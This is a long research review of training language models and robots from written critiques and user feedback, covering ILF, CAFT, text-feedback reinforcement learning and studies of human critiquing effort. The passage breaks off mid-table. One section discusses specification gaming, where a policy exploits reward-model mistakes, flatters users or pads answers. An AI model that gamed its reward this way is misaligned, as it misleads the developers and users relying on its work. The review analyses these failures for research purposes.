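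The larger study is *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hired 31 annotators to critique 5,000 summaries of posts by naming the most important shortcoming of each. In 77% of cases it was missing information. The annotators also chose between two other summaries of each post and wrote an ideal summary of their own, so the researchers could compare three kinds of feedback from the same people.

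The refiner now wrote five revisions, and a language model selected one by judging whether each incorporated the feedback. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat the annotators' own on up to 698 new posts. A method can have two scores because the researchers ran two evaluations with different sets of competitors.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, no further training | 22.5% | – |
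| Fine-tuned on its unrevised summaries | 27.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Existing model, best of 64 by a reward model trained on comparisons | above 31.3% | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 by the same reward model | – | 50.8% |

It is safer to treat ILF and fine-tuning on human summaries as equally good, although Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF is better. ILF leads by 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, but each score has a standard error of almost 2 points. Raters preferred the human summaries by a wide margin to the refinements that ILF trains on, so a model can apparently learn as much from imitating worse texts.

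Comparisons did better than critiques, but the test was uneven. The reward model selected from 64 summaries for each post, whereas ILF generated only one. On the other hand, an annotator needed about 62 seconds for a comparison and 183 for a critique, so the same working time would have produced three times as many comparisons. Writing an ideal summary took 196 seconds, hardly longer than a critique. Combining both kinds of feedback worked best, which suggests that the model learns different things from each.

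The result from 100 critiques did not replicate. With 100 of the new critiques, ILF won 19.6% of comparisons, the same as fine-tuning on unrevised summaries and less than the existing model. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the change in critiques explains the different result. They wrote the 2022 critiques themselves, with instructions to mention how to improve the summary, so those critiques often described the text they wanted. The annotators who wrote the new critiques could write whatever they liked, and choosing the refinement most similar to the critique no longer worked better than choosing at random.

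Repeating the procedure gave mixed results. After two or three rounds of 100 critiques each, the model was no better than one trained on the same number of first-round refinements. When the researchers pooled the refinements from all three rounds and trained a fresh model on them, it won 55.6% of comparisons with the first-round model. They suspect that a model trained in successive rounds loses some of what it learned in earlier rounds.

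### Repairing programs

Programs have the advantage that a computer can test them. Chen and colleagues used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model failed all 30 attempts at 321 of the tasks. For each of these tasks, an annotator picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it with as few edits as possible. After checks, 195 sets remained, each with a failed program, a critique and a repair. Each set took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

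The researchers first tested whether the model used the critiques. Given one worked example and the right critique, it repaired 13.8% of programs within ten tries, compared with 4.0% when the critique was of some other program. Both rates are low, so they trained a separate refiner on 44 of the human repairs. The refiner fixed 61% of 128 further programs within 30 tries, but did worse the more bugs a critique mentioned. They kept one passing refinement for each fixed program, which gave 78 training examples.

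The next table compares models trained on different solutions to the same 78 tasks. The first column of results is pass@1, the chance that a single program passes all the tests.

| Training examples | Pass@1 | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Solutions supplied with MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements based on human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

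The gain of 10 points over the untrained model is large for 78 examples. The 2024 paper's headline result is a rise from 22% to 36%, but the 22% is the score of a model whose pass@1 had been lowered by training on MBPP's solutions. The lead over human repairs is only 3 points on 100 test tasks. ILF also used demonstrations here, since its refiner had learned from 44 human repairs. When an older OpenAI model wrote both the critiques and the refinements, pass@1 was 25% at best.

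Chen and colleagues think that MBPP's solutions are too unlike what the model would write itself. More of these solutions than refinements had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their text low probability. A refinement keeps most of the model's own program and changes what was wrong, so the model has less to relearn. The summarization results partly fit this explanation, because refinements also had lower perplexity than human summaries under GPT-3. But fine-tuning on refinements changed GPT-3 more than fine-tuning on human summaries did, which was the opposite of what Scheurer and colleagues had expected.

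### Is imitating refinements safer than maximising reward?

The ILF paper also claims that learning from written critiques is safer than learning from comparisons. Learning from comparisons usually means training a reward model and then searching for behaviour that it scores highly. If people preferred the run that avoided the laptop, the reward model may have learned to favour detours, slow movements or cups held in the left gripper. A policy that maximises this reward will exploit whichever mistake raises it most. This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and flattering the user is one form of it. A written critique leaves less room for such confusion, and fine-tuning on a refinement trains the model to copy a fixed text instead of raising a score.

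Chen and colleagues also say that ILF's learning signal concerns the process and not just the outcome, and they cite Uesato and colleagues, who found that feedback on the process improves reasoning. This support is weak, because Uesato's critics labelled single steps, while ILF's critics commented on finished summaries and programs.

The claim still has some support. Any search for high scores moves a model away from where it started, and Scheurer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained on comparisons are more likely to pick up undesirable behaviour the further they move. For choosing the best of *N* samples, the distance is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. This gives 3.2 for the 64 summaries that the reward model chose among, and about 0.8 for the five refinements in ILF, so ILF puts much less pressure on its selector. But this protection comes from having only five candidates,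 and a developer who sampled thousands of refinements would lose it. The experiments measured quality and distance but not gaming, so they didn't test the claim.

The refiner is another weak point, because it may not follow the critique. Raters found that 57.4% of the selected refinements dealt with the critic's most important point, compared with 30.8% of refinements written without a critique. The model therefore learns from many texts that still have the fault the person complained about. Raters preferred the refinements written without a critique to the original summaries in 59.4% of comparisons, even though more than two thirds of these refinements left the main fault in place.

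The selector can't be relied on to catch this. Raters preferred its choice to a random refinement 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time. The longer refinements may really have been better here, because most of the critiques were about missing information. But a selector that always favoured length would also choose longer refinements when nothing was missing, and the model would learn to pad. Unit tests are stricter, but MBPP has only three per task, and a program can pass all three and fail on other inputs. Chen and colleagues also point out that a program may pass without following the critique, by solving the task in some other way.

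Later work suggests that refiners ignore critiques for more than one reason. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collected written feedback on model responses, along with human edits that apply it. A model trained on these edits often returned the original response unchanged, which the human editors had not done. To correct this, *HelpSteer3* added a second dataset that pairs good edits with bad ones, including unchanged copies of the original response, so that the model learns to tell them apart.

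*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar tendency to copy in small models that call software tools. After a call failed, all six models became more likely to write exactly the same call again, and they did so in 19% of cases. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in their input, regardless of the message that followed it. These were automatic error messages, not human critiques, but ILF's refiner also has the faulty answer in its input.

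Larger models also fail to take in all of the feedback they are given. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found this in models including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, using critiques generated by another model. Neither the models' confidence nor the difficulty of the reasoning explained the failures, and changing how the models sampled their answers helped only a little. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the failure rates may have fallen since.

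### What people's comments still add

ILF's experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used GPT-3 and a small code model, and the longest summaries had 48 tokens. Chen and colleagues left open whether the method would work on longer outputs. Researchers kept using the cycle of critique, revision and fine-tuning after those models became outdated, largely with models instead of people writing the critiques. Scheurer and colleagues count Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training a chat assistant, as an early case of this.

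Other researchers kept the feedback as text but changed how they trained the model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its method, ALT, reduced toxicity more than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched PPO's performance on summarization with 20% of the samples.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether human comments are still worth collecting if models can find their own faults. It used 1,000 samples of naturally occurring user feedback. A large and a small model each revised the faulty responses, once with the user's comment and once without it. The comments raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

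The test somewhat favours the version that was given the comment, because an issue counted as resolved if the new response fixed the user's complaint, and the other version wasn't given that complaint. But people are asked for comments precisely because they can supply this information. Whether a summary should mention the writer's age, or a robot should be careful around a laptop, depends on what the person cares about, which can't always be inferred from the task.

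### Comments on robot runs

A comment on a robot's behaviour has to change a movement rather than a text. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) use comments such as "move farther from the stove", which a person gives after watching one run. Such a comment gives the direction of the correction but not the reason for it.

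Their method represents both runs and comments as vectors. To train it, the researchers collected pairs of runs with a sentence describing how run B differs from run A. If *φ* is the vector for a run and *ψ* the vector for a sentence, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\psi^{\top}(\varphi_B - \varphi_A)\right)$$

where *σ* is the logistic curve. This makes the sentence's vector point in the direction from A to B. Adding the vector for "farther from the laptop" to that of the coffee run then gives *φ* + *ψ*, an imagined run that keeps the cup farther away.

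The robot treats the comment as a comparison that the imagined run has won, and fits a reward function *r* to it:

$$P(\text{imagined run better}) = \frac{e^{r(\varphi+\psi)}}{e^{r(\varphi+\psi)} + e^{r(\varphi)}}$$

The method also learns from what the person did not mention. Someone who could have said "move faster" but chose to talk about the laptop probably cares more about the laptop. The method therefore trains *r* to prefer the imagined run over the runs that other comments would have produced. In simulation, combining the two sources of information worked better than using either one alone. The assumption that people mention what matters most to them is plausible, though they may also mention whatever is easiest to notice.

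Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 comments in one session and 20 comparisons in another, and half of them started with comments. Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for comments, and ratings of the behaviour the robot learned from them were also significantly better overall. A comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing, because the person had to watch only one run. Nine people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but six found comments convenient, compared with eight for comparisons.

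The robot's task was easier because it chose its behaviour from recorded runs instead of planning a new one. It could understand comments only about objects that appeared in its training data. The pan was the only hazard, so nobody could test whether the robot would apply a comment about one object to another.

Two projects from 2026 let people say more. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, 20 people commented freely on a simulated robot's attempts at 20 tasks. A language model paraphrased each comment, labelled it with the action, objects and scene it referred to, and stored it in a "skillbook" that the robot uses on later tasks. The robot then tried the same part of the task again. People could interrupt the robot at any time, so some comments were real-time feedback rather than critiques of completed attempts.

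*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes back to inferring a reward function, but lets the comments change which features the reward depends on. A comment could therefore add the feature for exam papers that the coffee robot lacked. In the user study, people watched a run, described what should change, and saw a new run after the robot had updated its reward. The system, FLEX, had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. However, participants saw the ideal run next to the robot's, so they were only describing the difference between the two, not expressing their own wishes.

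## Training language-model agents on critiques of their own runs

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026 that train language-model agents on critiques, another model writes the critiques. These experiments test whether critiques are a useful training signal, but not whether people can write critiques of this kind. Several also give the model critic privileged information, such as the correct sequence of actions, which few human critics would have.

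### Learning to explain a mistake

Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a method from Zeng and colleagues, teaches an agent to explain its own mistakes as well as correct them. It keeps the critiques for training, whereas ILF, the critique-and-refine method of Chen and colleagues, uses critiques to produce improved answers and then trains the model only on those answers.

Suppose an airline's agent is serving a customer who wants a later flight. On its sixth turn, the agent changes the booking without asking whether the customer accepts the extra $84 charge, although the airline's policy requires it to ask. After the run, the critic labels this turn incorrect and writes a one-sentence explanation from the agent's point of view: "I changed the flight before the customer had agreed to the extra cost." The critic also adds the correct action, which is to send a message that states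 the price and asks for a yes or no.

Let *h*ₜ be everything the agent has seen and done before turn *t*, *a*ₜ its action at that turn, *c*ₜ the critique and *ã*ₜ the corrected action. CAFT makes a training pair from each turn, with what the agent reads to the left of the arrow and what it learns to write to the right:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{correct turn:} &\quad h_t \;\longrightarrow\; a_t \\ \text{incorrect turn:} &\quad h_t + a_t + \rho \;\longrightarrow\; c_t + \tilde{a}_t \end{aligned}$$

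The plus signs join pieces of text, and *ρ* is a fixed message telling the agent that its last action was a mistake and asking it to explain and correct the mistake. For the sixth turn in the example, the left side contains the conversation, the premature booking change and the fixed message. The right side contains the explanation and the question to the customer.

Correct turns train the agent to repeat what it did, at a tenth of the weight of the other examples. Removing them lowered one student model's success rate from 60.3% to 53.2%, probably because every remaining example began with a mistake, while most turns in a real run are correct.

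The fixed message and the critic are used only during training. The deployed agent does not criticise itself as it acts, so practice in explaining mistakes can help only by improving its ordinary actions. The practice does improve them, but Zeng and colleagues do not establish why.

### Critiques against corrected actions

The researchers trained four small or medium-sized student models, three of them Gemma 4 models from Google and one a Nemotron 3 model from Nvidia. The largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, was also the critic. The researchers used two tests. In the airline and retail part of τ²-Bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes database records while following a written policy. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

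The critic judged each run turn by turn, seeing the conversation only up to that turn. On τ²-Bench it also had the reference actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. On WebShop it had the specification of the right product. Its instructions were to let doubtful actions pass.

Zeng and colleagues tested what the critiques contributed by varying what the students learned from each mistake while keeping the runs and annotations the same. The last column gives the average success rate over the eight combinations of student and test.

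| Training | What the agent reads | What it learns to write | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.8% |
| Corrected actions alone | Conversation without the mistake | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| CAFT, correction only | Conversation, mistake, fixed message | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| CAFT, critique only | Conversation, mistake, fixed message | Critique | 57.4% |
| Full CAFT | Conversation, mistake, fixed message | Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

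Full CAFT did better than training on corrected actions alone in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average. Training on critiques without corrections also did better than training on corrections without critiques in all eight, by 5.0 points on average. Keeping the mistake in view made little difference by itself.

The critiques helped in every setting, but one setting inflates both averages. Nemotron's success rate on WebShop was 31.6% with corrected actions alone and 58.9% with full CAFT. Without that setting, the averages fall from 8.4 to 5.6 points and from 5.0 to 3.1 points.

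Reasons are also hard to separate from instructions. One of the example sentences in the critic's WebShop prompt is "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which leaves little doubt about what to do next. Students trained only on such sentences were therefore still learning much of the correction. The comparison shows that an explanation can teach more than a bare corrected action, but not that a reason would help if it gave no hint of the remedy.

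### How much the critic has to know

Zeng and colleagues repeated the τ²-Bench experiment with a critic that had no privileged information, only the conversation, policy and list of tools available to the agent. For the three smaller students, success after full CAFT was 7.5 points lower on average than with the informed critic, a loss of about half their gain over no training. The smallest Gemma model lost the most, dropping from 46.6% to 34.2%, below the 35.9% it had reached when trained on corrected actions from the informed critic. When the critic kept the privileged information but received a minimal prompt instead of detailed instructions, success fell by only 2.7 points.

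The critic does not have to be a stronger model than the agent. When the 31-billion-parameter Gemma learned from critiques it had written itself using privileged information, its success rate rose by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 points on WebShop. The model had fallen short as an agent partly because it lacked information that it had as a critic.

In a further test of which mistakes the agents had stopped making, the critic watched new runs and replaced every action it considered wrong. On WebShop, it corrected the untrained Nemotron 6.0 times per run and the CAFT-trained version 2.7 times. But with these corrections, the trained version succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 81% for the untrained one, and the two smaller Gemma students also succeeded less often after training. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to avoid the errors this critic catches, while the errors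 it misses had become more damaging. On τ²-Bench, the trained agents needed fewer corrections and succeeded more often.

*CAST* tries to train a critic that does not need privileged information. A teacher model annotated 2,500 customer-service runs for an online shop, and a smaller critic learned to reproduce its labels and reasons using only what was visible at each turn. The critic looked for invented facts, broken rules and misused tools. It then commented on new runs as they happened, and the agent trained on the successful runs with the comments included.

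A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 26.1% of the shop tasks, up from 7.2% before training. Plain imitation of successful runs, without critiques, did slightly better, at 27.6%. The critiques did make the agent more consistent. It solved 16.5% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 12.2% for plain imitation. On airline tasks, which were not part of the training, the agent's success rate fell from 32.5% to 19.0% with critiques and to 13.5% with plain imitation.

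### Expert runs, second rounds and later reinforcement learning

If a stronger model is available, the obvious alternative to CAFT is to train the student on the stronger model's runs of the tasks. Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods for the three smaller students and, on τ²-Bench, also tried an equal mixture of them.

| Student | τ²-Bench: expert runs | τ²-Bench: CAFT | τ²-Bench: mixture | WebShop: expert runs | WebShop: CAFT |
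|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 53.7% | 19.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.8% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 53.3% | 60.3% | 56.0% | 15.0% | 58.9% |

On WebShop, all three students performed worse after learning to imitate the expert than before training. They picked up its habit of searching for more products but didn't learn when to stop, so they searched until they ran out of turns. A critique of the student's own run can address such a failure directly, because the run contains it. On τ²-Bench, expert runs worked slightly better than critiques for the two Gemma students, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The expert runs probably showed these students ways of handling a task that they rarely found themselves.

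A second round of CAFT, with new runs and new critiques, raised WebShop success by another 5.3 points on average. On τ²-Bench, it helped the two smaller Gemma students a little, but the other two got worse.

A single case study, with Nemotron on τ²-Bench, also used CAFT as preparation for reinforcement learning. After 300 training steps, the agent that started from CAFT had a success rate on held-out tasks about 5 points higher than agents that started from expert runs or from the original model. The agent that started from expert runs earned more reward in training than the one that started from the original model, but did no better on the held-out tasks. This suggests that imitating an expert's solutions can make an agent better at the practice tasks without helping on new ones.

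### Text feedback inside reinforcement learning

CAFT learns from a fixed collection of annotated runs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new attempts and usually learns from a single number for each. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, looked for ways to add written critiques to this process. A model answers a prompt *x*₀ with *y*₀ and receives a critique *c*₀. It then writes a revised answer *y*₁ to a longer prompt *x*₁, which contains *x*₀, *y*₀ and *c*₀.

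The first answer is the one that matters, because the model's users won't provide critiques. Rewarding both answers, the obvious approach, may only teach the model to use critiques well. The researchers therefore propose two ways to improve the first answer.

In self-distillation, the model learns to give the revised answer straight away. The training step moves the model's weights in the direction

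$$A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0), \qquad A(y_1) = R(x_0, y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_0, y_0^{i})$$

so that *y*₁ becomes a more likely response to the original prompt if *A* is positive and a less likely one if it is negative. *R* is the reward, and the sum is the average reward of *N* first attempts.

Comparing revisions with first attempts lets the model learn from critiques even when every revision is correct. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, for an average reward of 0.25, and the critiques make every revision correct. Each revision then has an advantage of 0.75. If the algorithm compared the revisions with each other, as GRPO normally would, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the most helpful critiques. An incorrect revision, compared with the same first attempts, would have an advantage of −0.25, so the model also learns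 what to avoid. ILF lacks this signal because it trains only on revisions selected as good.

This update is biased, because the revised answers come from a model that has read the critique. The standard remedy is to weight each answer by π(*y*₁|*x*₀)/π(*y*₁|*x*₁), the ratio of its probabilities without and with the critique. Over a long text that ratio becomes extreme. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better results without the weights, despite the bias.

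The second method, feedback prediction, asks the model to predict the critique of its own answer. Training then maximises the usual reward minus a penalty proportional to

$$-\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$$

with a prompt that asks for a critique. This is close to what CAFT does with its critique-only pairs. It is particularly useful on hard tasks: a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets almost no information from the reward, but it gets a critique of every failure.

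The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the critiques. The table shows how good the learner's first answers were after training.

| Task | Before training | Reward for one answer | Reward for both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
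| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics)* | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (story writing, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

\* After training on a separate set of mathematics problems called DAPO.

Both methods helped greatly on two of the puzzles and modestly on mathematics. Song and colleagues conclude that simply rewarding both answers does little for the first answer. Binary Matrix is an exception, where it raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

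The researchers also tested replacing the critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content may have come from the critic's greater knowledge, since the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner. None of these tasks was an agent run. Each attempt was one piece of text, so the critic never had to trace a failure back through dozens of actions.

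### Three other uses of the text

Critique-GRPO (2025) uses a critique to repair a failed answer, then adds the repaired version to the attempts that the model learns from. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO's successor, GOLF. In GOLF, the model reads all of its failed answers to a prompt together with their critiques, then writes new answers that can combine the usable parts of each.

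GOLF adds a successful new answer only when the model's own attempts are failing. If eight attempts all fail, each reward equals the average, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Replacing one failure with a success raises the average to 0.125. The success then has an advantage of 0.875, and each remaining failure has an advantage of −0.125. GOLF also trains the model to write better revisions, which supply better examples.

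On tests of chat and creative writing with a Llama model, GOLF scored 50.2 on average and Critique-GRPO scored 40.9. With a Qwen model, the averages were 69.3 and 67.0. The Qwen comparison is more reliable, because almost half of GOLF's lead with Llama comes from one very high score, which does not match the much smaller gain reported in the paper's text for the same test. GOLF also reached the same level as training on rewards alone in a little under half as many training steps.

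A third method, *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trains one model to act, criticise and revise, so it needs no outside critic. Given a situation and an action, the model first predicts in words how the rest of the run will go. To train this prediction, the algorithm takes the recorded next step, has the model predict what follows, and merges the two into one description that the original prediction should match. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains numerical value estimates in the same way. The model then turns its prediction into a critique, revises the action, and learns to take the revised action from the start.

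This critic learns from recorded steps and final rewards, without reference answers. It can therefore predict what an action will lead to, whereas the critic in CAFT compares the action with the right one. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 56% and 52%. In mathematics, where the whole solution counts as one action, the method had no consistent advantage.

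Hong and colleagues also measured how well the critic's judgements predicted the outcome. On retail tasks, its written critiques accounted for 33% of the variation in results, up from 18% before training. A critic that produced only numbers predicted results better, accounting for 41%, but the researchers say written critiques give the agent something to act on when it revises.

### Judging the work between two user messages

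Users often comment on agents unprompted, but rarely in a form that an algorithm can use. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to extract a training signal from about 38,000 conversations between people and coding agents.

The researchers split each conversation into segments to judge separately. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. A conversation can go on indefinitely and change direction several times, so a verdict on all of it would mean little. The user often evaluates a segment in their next message.

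For some segments there is also an objective outcome, called code survival. This is the share of the agent's lines that remain in the version of the code that the project finally accepts:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines still present in the final version}}{\text{lines the agent added or changed}}$$

If an agent wrote 100 lines and 60 remain, its survival score is 0.6. Only 4% of the roughly 152,000 segments had a survival score, since most could not be traced to a change in the final code.

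To use the rest, Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate every segment with up to 24 features. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Others record how the user responded, for example with a correction, frustration or a request to undo the work. When users asked to undo or remove something, the code's chance of surviving was 13 points lower. Wang and colleagues then trained a small critic to predict survival and the features, including the user's reactions, from the agent's work alone.

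When comparing a segment whose code survived with one whose code did not, this critic ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks, where automatic tests decide success, was correct 45% of the time. The features were most useful for choosing among finished attempts. On 148 software problems that the agents solved only some of the time, picking the attempt the critic ranked highest out of eight gave a correct solution 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick.

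The critic was much less useful for training the agent. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on segments that the critic had rated highly, and the model solved 239 of 500 problems, six more than before. Training on the same number of segments whose code people had kept in full raised the total by 19, so the code people kept was a better guide than the critic's predictions of what they would keep.

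### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the intermediate critic. Their method asks what the model would have written if it had known how the user was going to respond. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the model's answer and *o* the user's next message. For each token *y*ᵢ of the answer, the method calculates

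$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *y* with the subscript <*i* is the part of the answer before that token. A positive value means that the token looks better in hindsight, and training makes it more likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the first superfluous word had a probability of 0.5 originally and 0.05 once the model has seen the complaint, its value is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The "yes" can keep its probability. One complaint thus assigns separate credit to every word, without a critic to mark them.

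The training data came from 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had signalled approval or dissatisfaction. Most of the gains were modest. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. With conversations picked at random, the larger model improved less and also lost a little on mathematics and coding. Older GPT models had written the answers in these conversations, so the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' responses.

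The comments came from real people, so this is one of the few results here that applies directly to human critics. But these people were commenting on chat answers, which they could read in full, rather than on agent runs. The method also trains the model towards whatever the user seems to want, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

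*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. It treats whatever follows an action as feedback, including a user's repeated question or correction, and infers from it how good the action was and what the agent should have done. The agent can then learn while people use it.

### When a satisfied user is wrong

An agent that learns from follow-up messages has to decide which ones report success. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when it gets this wrong. Small Qwen3 agents worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most conditions the judge relied on the reactions of simulated users, and in some the agent judged itself.

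In WebShop, agents that trained only on true successes improved from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own work averaged 55 after one week but only 27 after two. By contrast, the Gemma model in CAFT improved by criticising itself. It had access to the right answers, although it was also far larger than the WebShop agents and trained for only one or two rounds.

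A separate model that judged attempts from the users' reactions did better in some cases, but it could mistake politeness for approval. Three of five agents collapsed after the first night because the judge had accepted one to three attempts in which the shopper bought nothing, thanked the agent for trying, and left. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. Four of five agents trained with it stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks. They then declined for unclear reasons, and by day 60 they scored between 9 and 22.

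On τ²-Bench, the judge interpreted the customers' responses correctly, but the customers can't see the database and were often satisfied when the agent had failed. One customer asked to cancel several flights and said that everything was perfect, although the agent had not completed the task. Of the conversations that the judge accepted as successes, 80% were failures. After training on the accepted conversations, agents with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. The customers' mistakes don't explain the whole drop, because agents trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%.

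### Which results should hold for human critics

CAFT's training pairs don't depend on who wrote the critique, so a person's comment could replace *c*ₜ, with a model rewriting it in the first person and supplying the corrected action. Zeng and colleagues suggest users' feedback as a natural next source, but they haven't tried it. An explanation should still be more useful than a verdict or correction alone if the person identifies the right mistake, but the advantage may be smaller. CAFT's critic checked every turn of 16 runs per task, whereas a person would comment on only a few turns and might pick the wrong ones in a long run.

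The results that rely on privileged information are harder to transfer, because different people know different parts of it. An airline customer knows which flight they wanted, which corresponds to the hidden instructions that CAFT's critic could read, but doesn't know the airline's policy or what the agent wrote to the database. A supervisor with access to the booking system could check both, but might have to guess what the customer wanted. The coffee drinker is better placed than either, because they can see the cup and the laptop and know what they wanted.

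In the τ²-Bench experiment, Zeng and colleagues withheld the customer's instructions, the reference actions and the grading criteria from the critic all at once, so the 7.5-point loss does not establish whether a customer or a supervisor would make the better critic. A critic given only the customer's instructions would better imitate a real customer, and one given only the reference actions would be closer to a supervisor.

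## What critiquing demands of the human

Learning from human critiques is practical only if critiquing isn't too demanding. Researchers often assume it isn't, because judging how well a task was done seems easier than doing it. For example, someone who can't drive can still see that a car is badly parked.

### The case for judging

Argall and colleagues (2007) argued that human teachers are generally better at assigning credit to performances than to algorithms. A teacher who critiques a performance only has to say, for example, that the cup should not have gone over the laptop, and does not have to guess which signal would make the software change in the right way. This is a reason to let people judge behaviour, but it does not show that judging a run is easier than performing it, because the experiment measured how much the robot improved and did not measure the teacher's effort.

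In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) hypothesised that feedback needs less expertise than demonstration, because a person can evaluate the consequences of an action without knowing the best one. They also hypothesised that feedback takes less mental effort. Sixteen undergraduates taught one agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and another to drive an underpowered car up a hill, a standard test called Mountain Car. Each student taught once by controlling the agent and once by pressing keys for reward and punishment while it acted.

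The agents learned more from demonstrations than from feedback on both tasks. But there was almost no difference between the methods when students used them second, after teaching the same task the other way. Knox and colleagues tentatively concluded that people should be able to perform a new task, or see it performed well, before they teach it by feedback. That goes against the idea that judging needs less expertise than demonstrating. But the evidence is weak, because only two students used feedback second on the pole task, the researchers changed the instructions partway through, and they ran no significance tests.

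The claim is better supported for physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who chose between robot runs with 12 people from an earlier study who had guided a robot arm by hand. The first group rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, and the second at 31.7. There was no evidence that choosing took more mental work. The first group compared runs rather than critiquing them, but a critic also only has to watch.

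### Verdicts are easy and marks are hard

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested mental effort most directly, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They recruited people online and analysed answers from 144 of them, 72 in each of two task domains. Each person tried four ways of giving information, with five questions for each, and the researchers balanced the order.

The goal in the first domain was to land a spacecraft upright between two flags in a simple video game. Participants flew the craft with the keyboard, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of a landing attempt, chose the better of two videos, or used a slider to select the best part of one video. The second domain was photo captioning. Participants typed a one-word caption, approved or rejected a caption, chose between two captions, or selected the parts of the picture that best justified a caption.

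The researchers timed the answers and asked participants how confident they were in each one. After each set of questions, participants rated their mental effort, their frustration and how usable the method was. As a second measure of mental load, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking up more attention.

| Measure | Lander | Captions | Main differences |
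|---|---|---|---|
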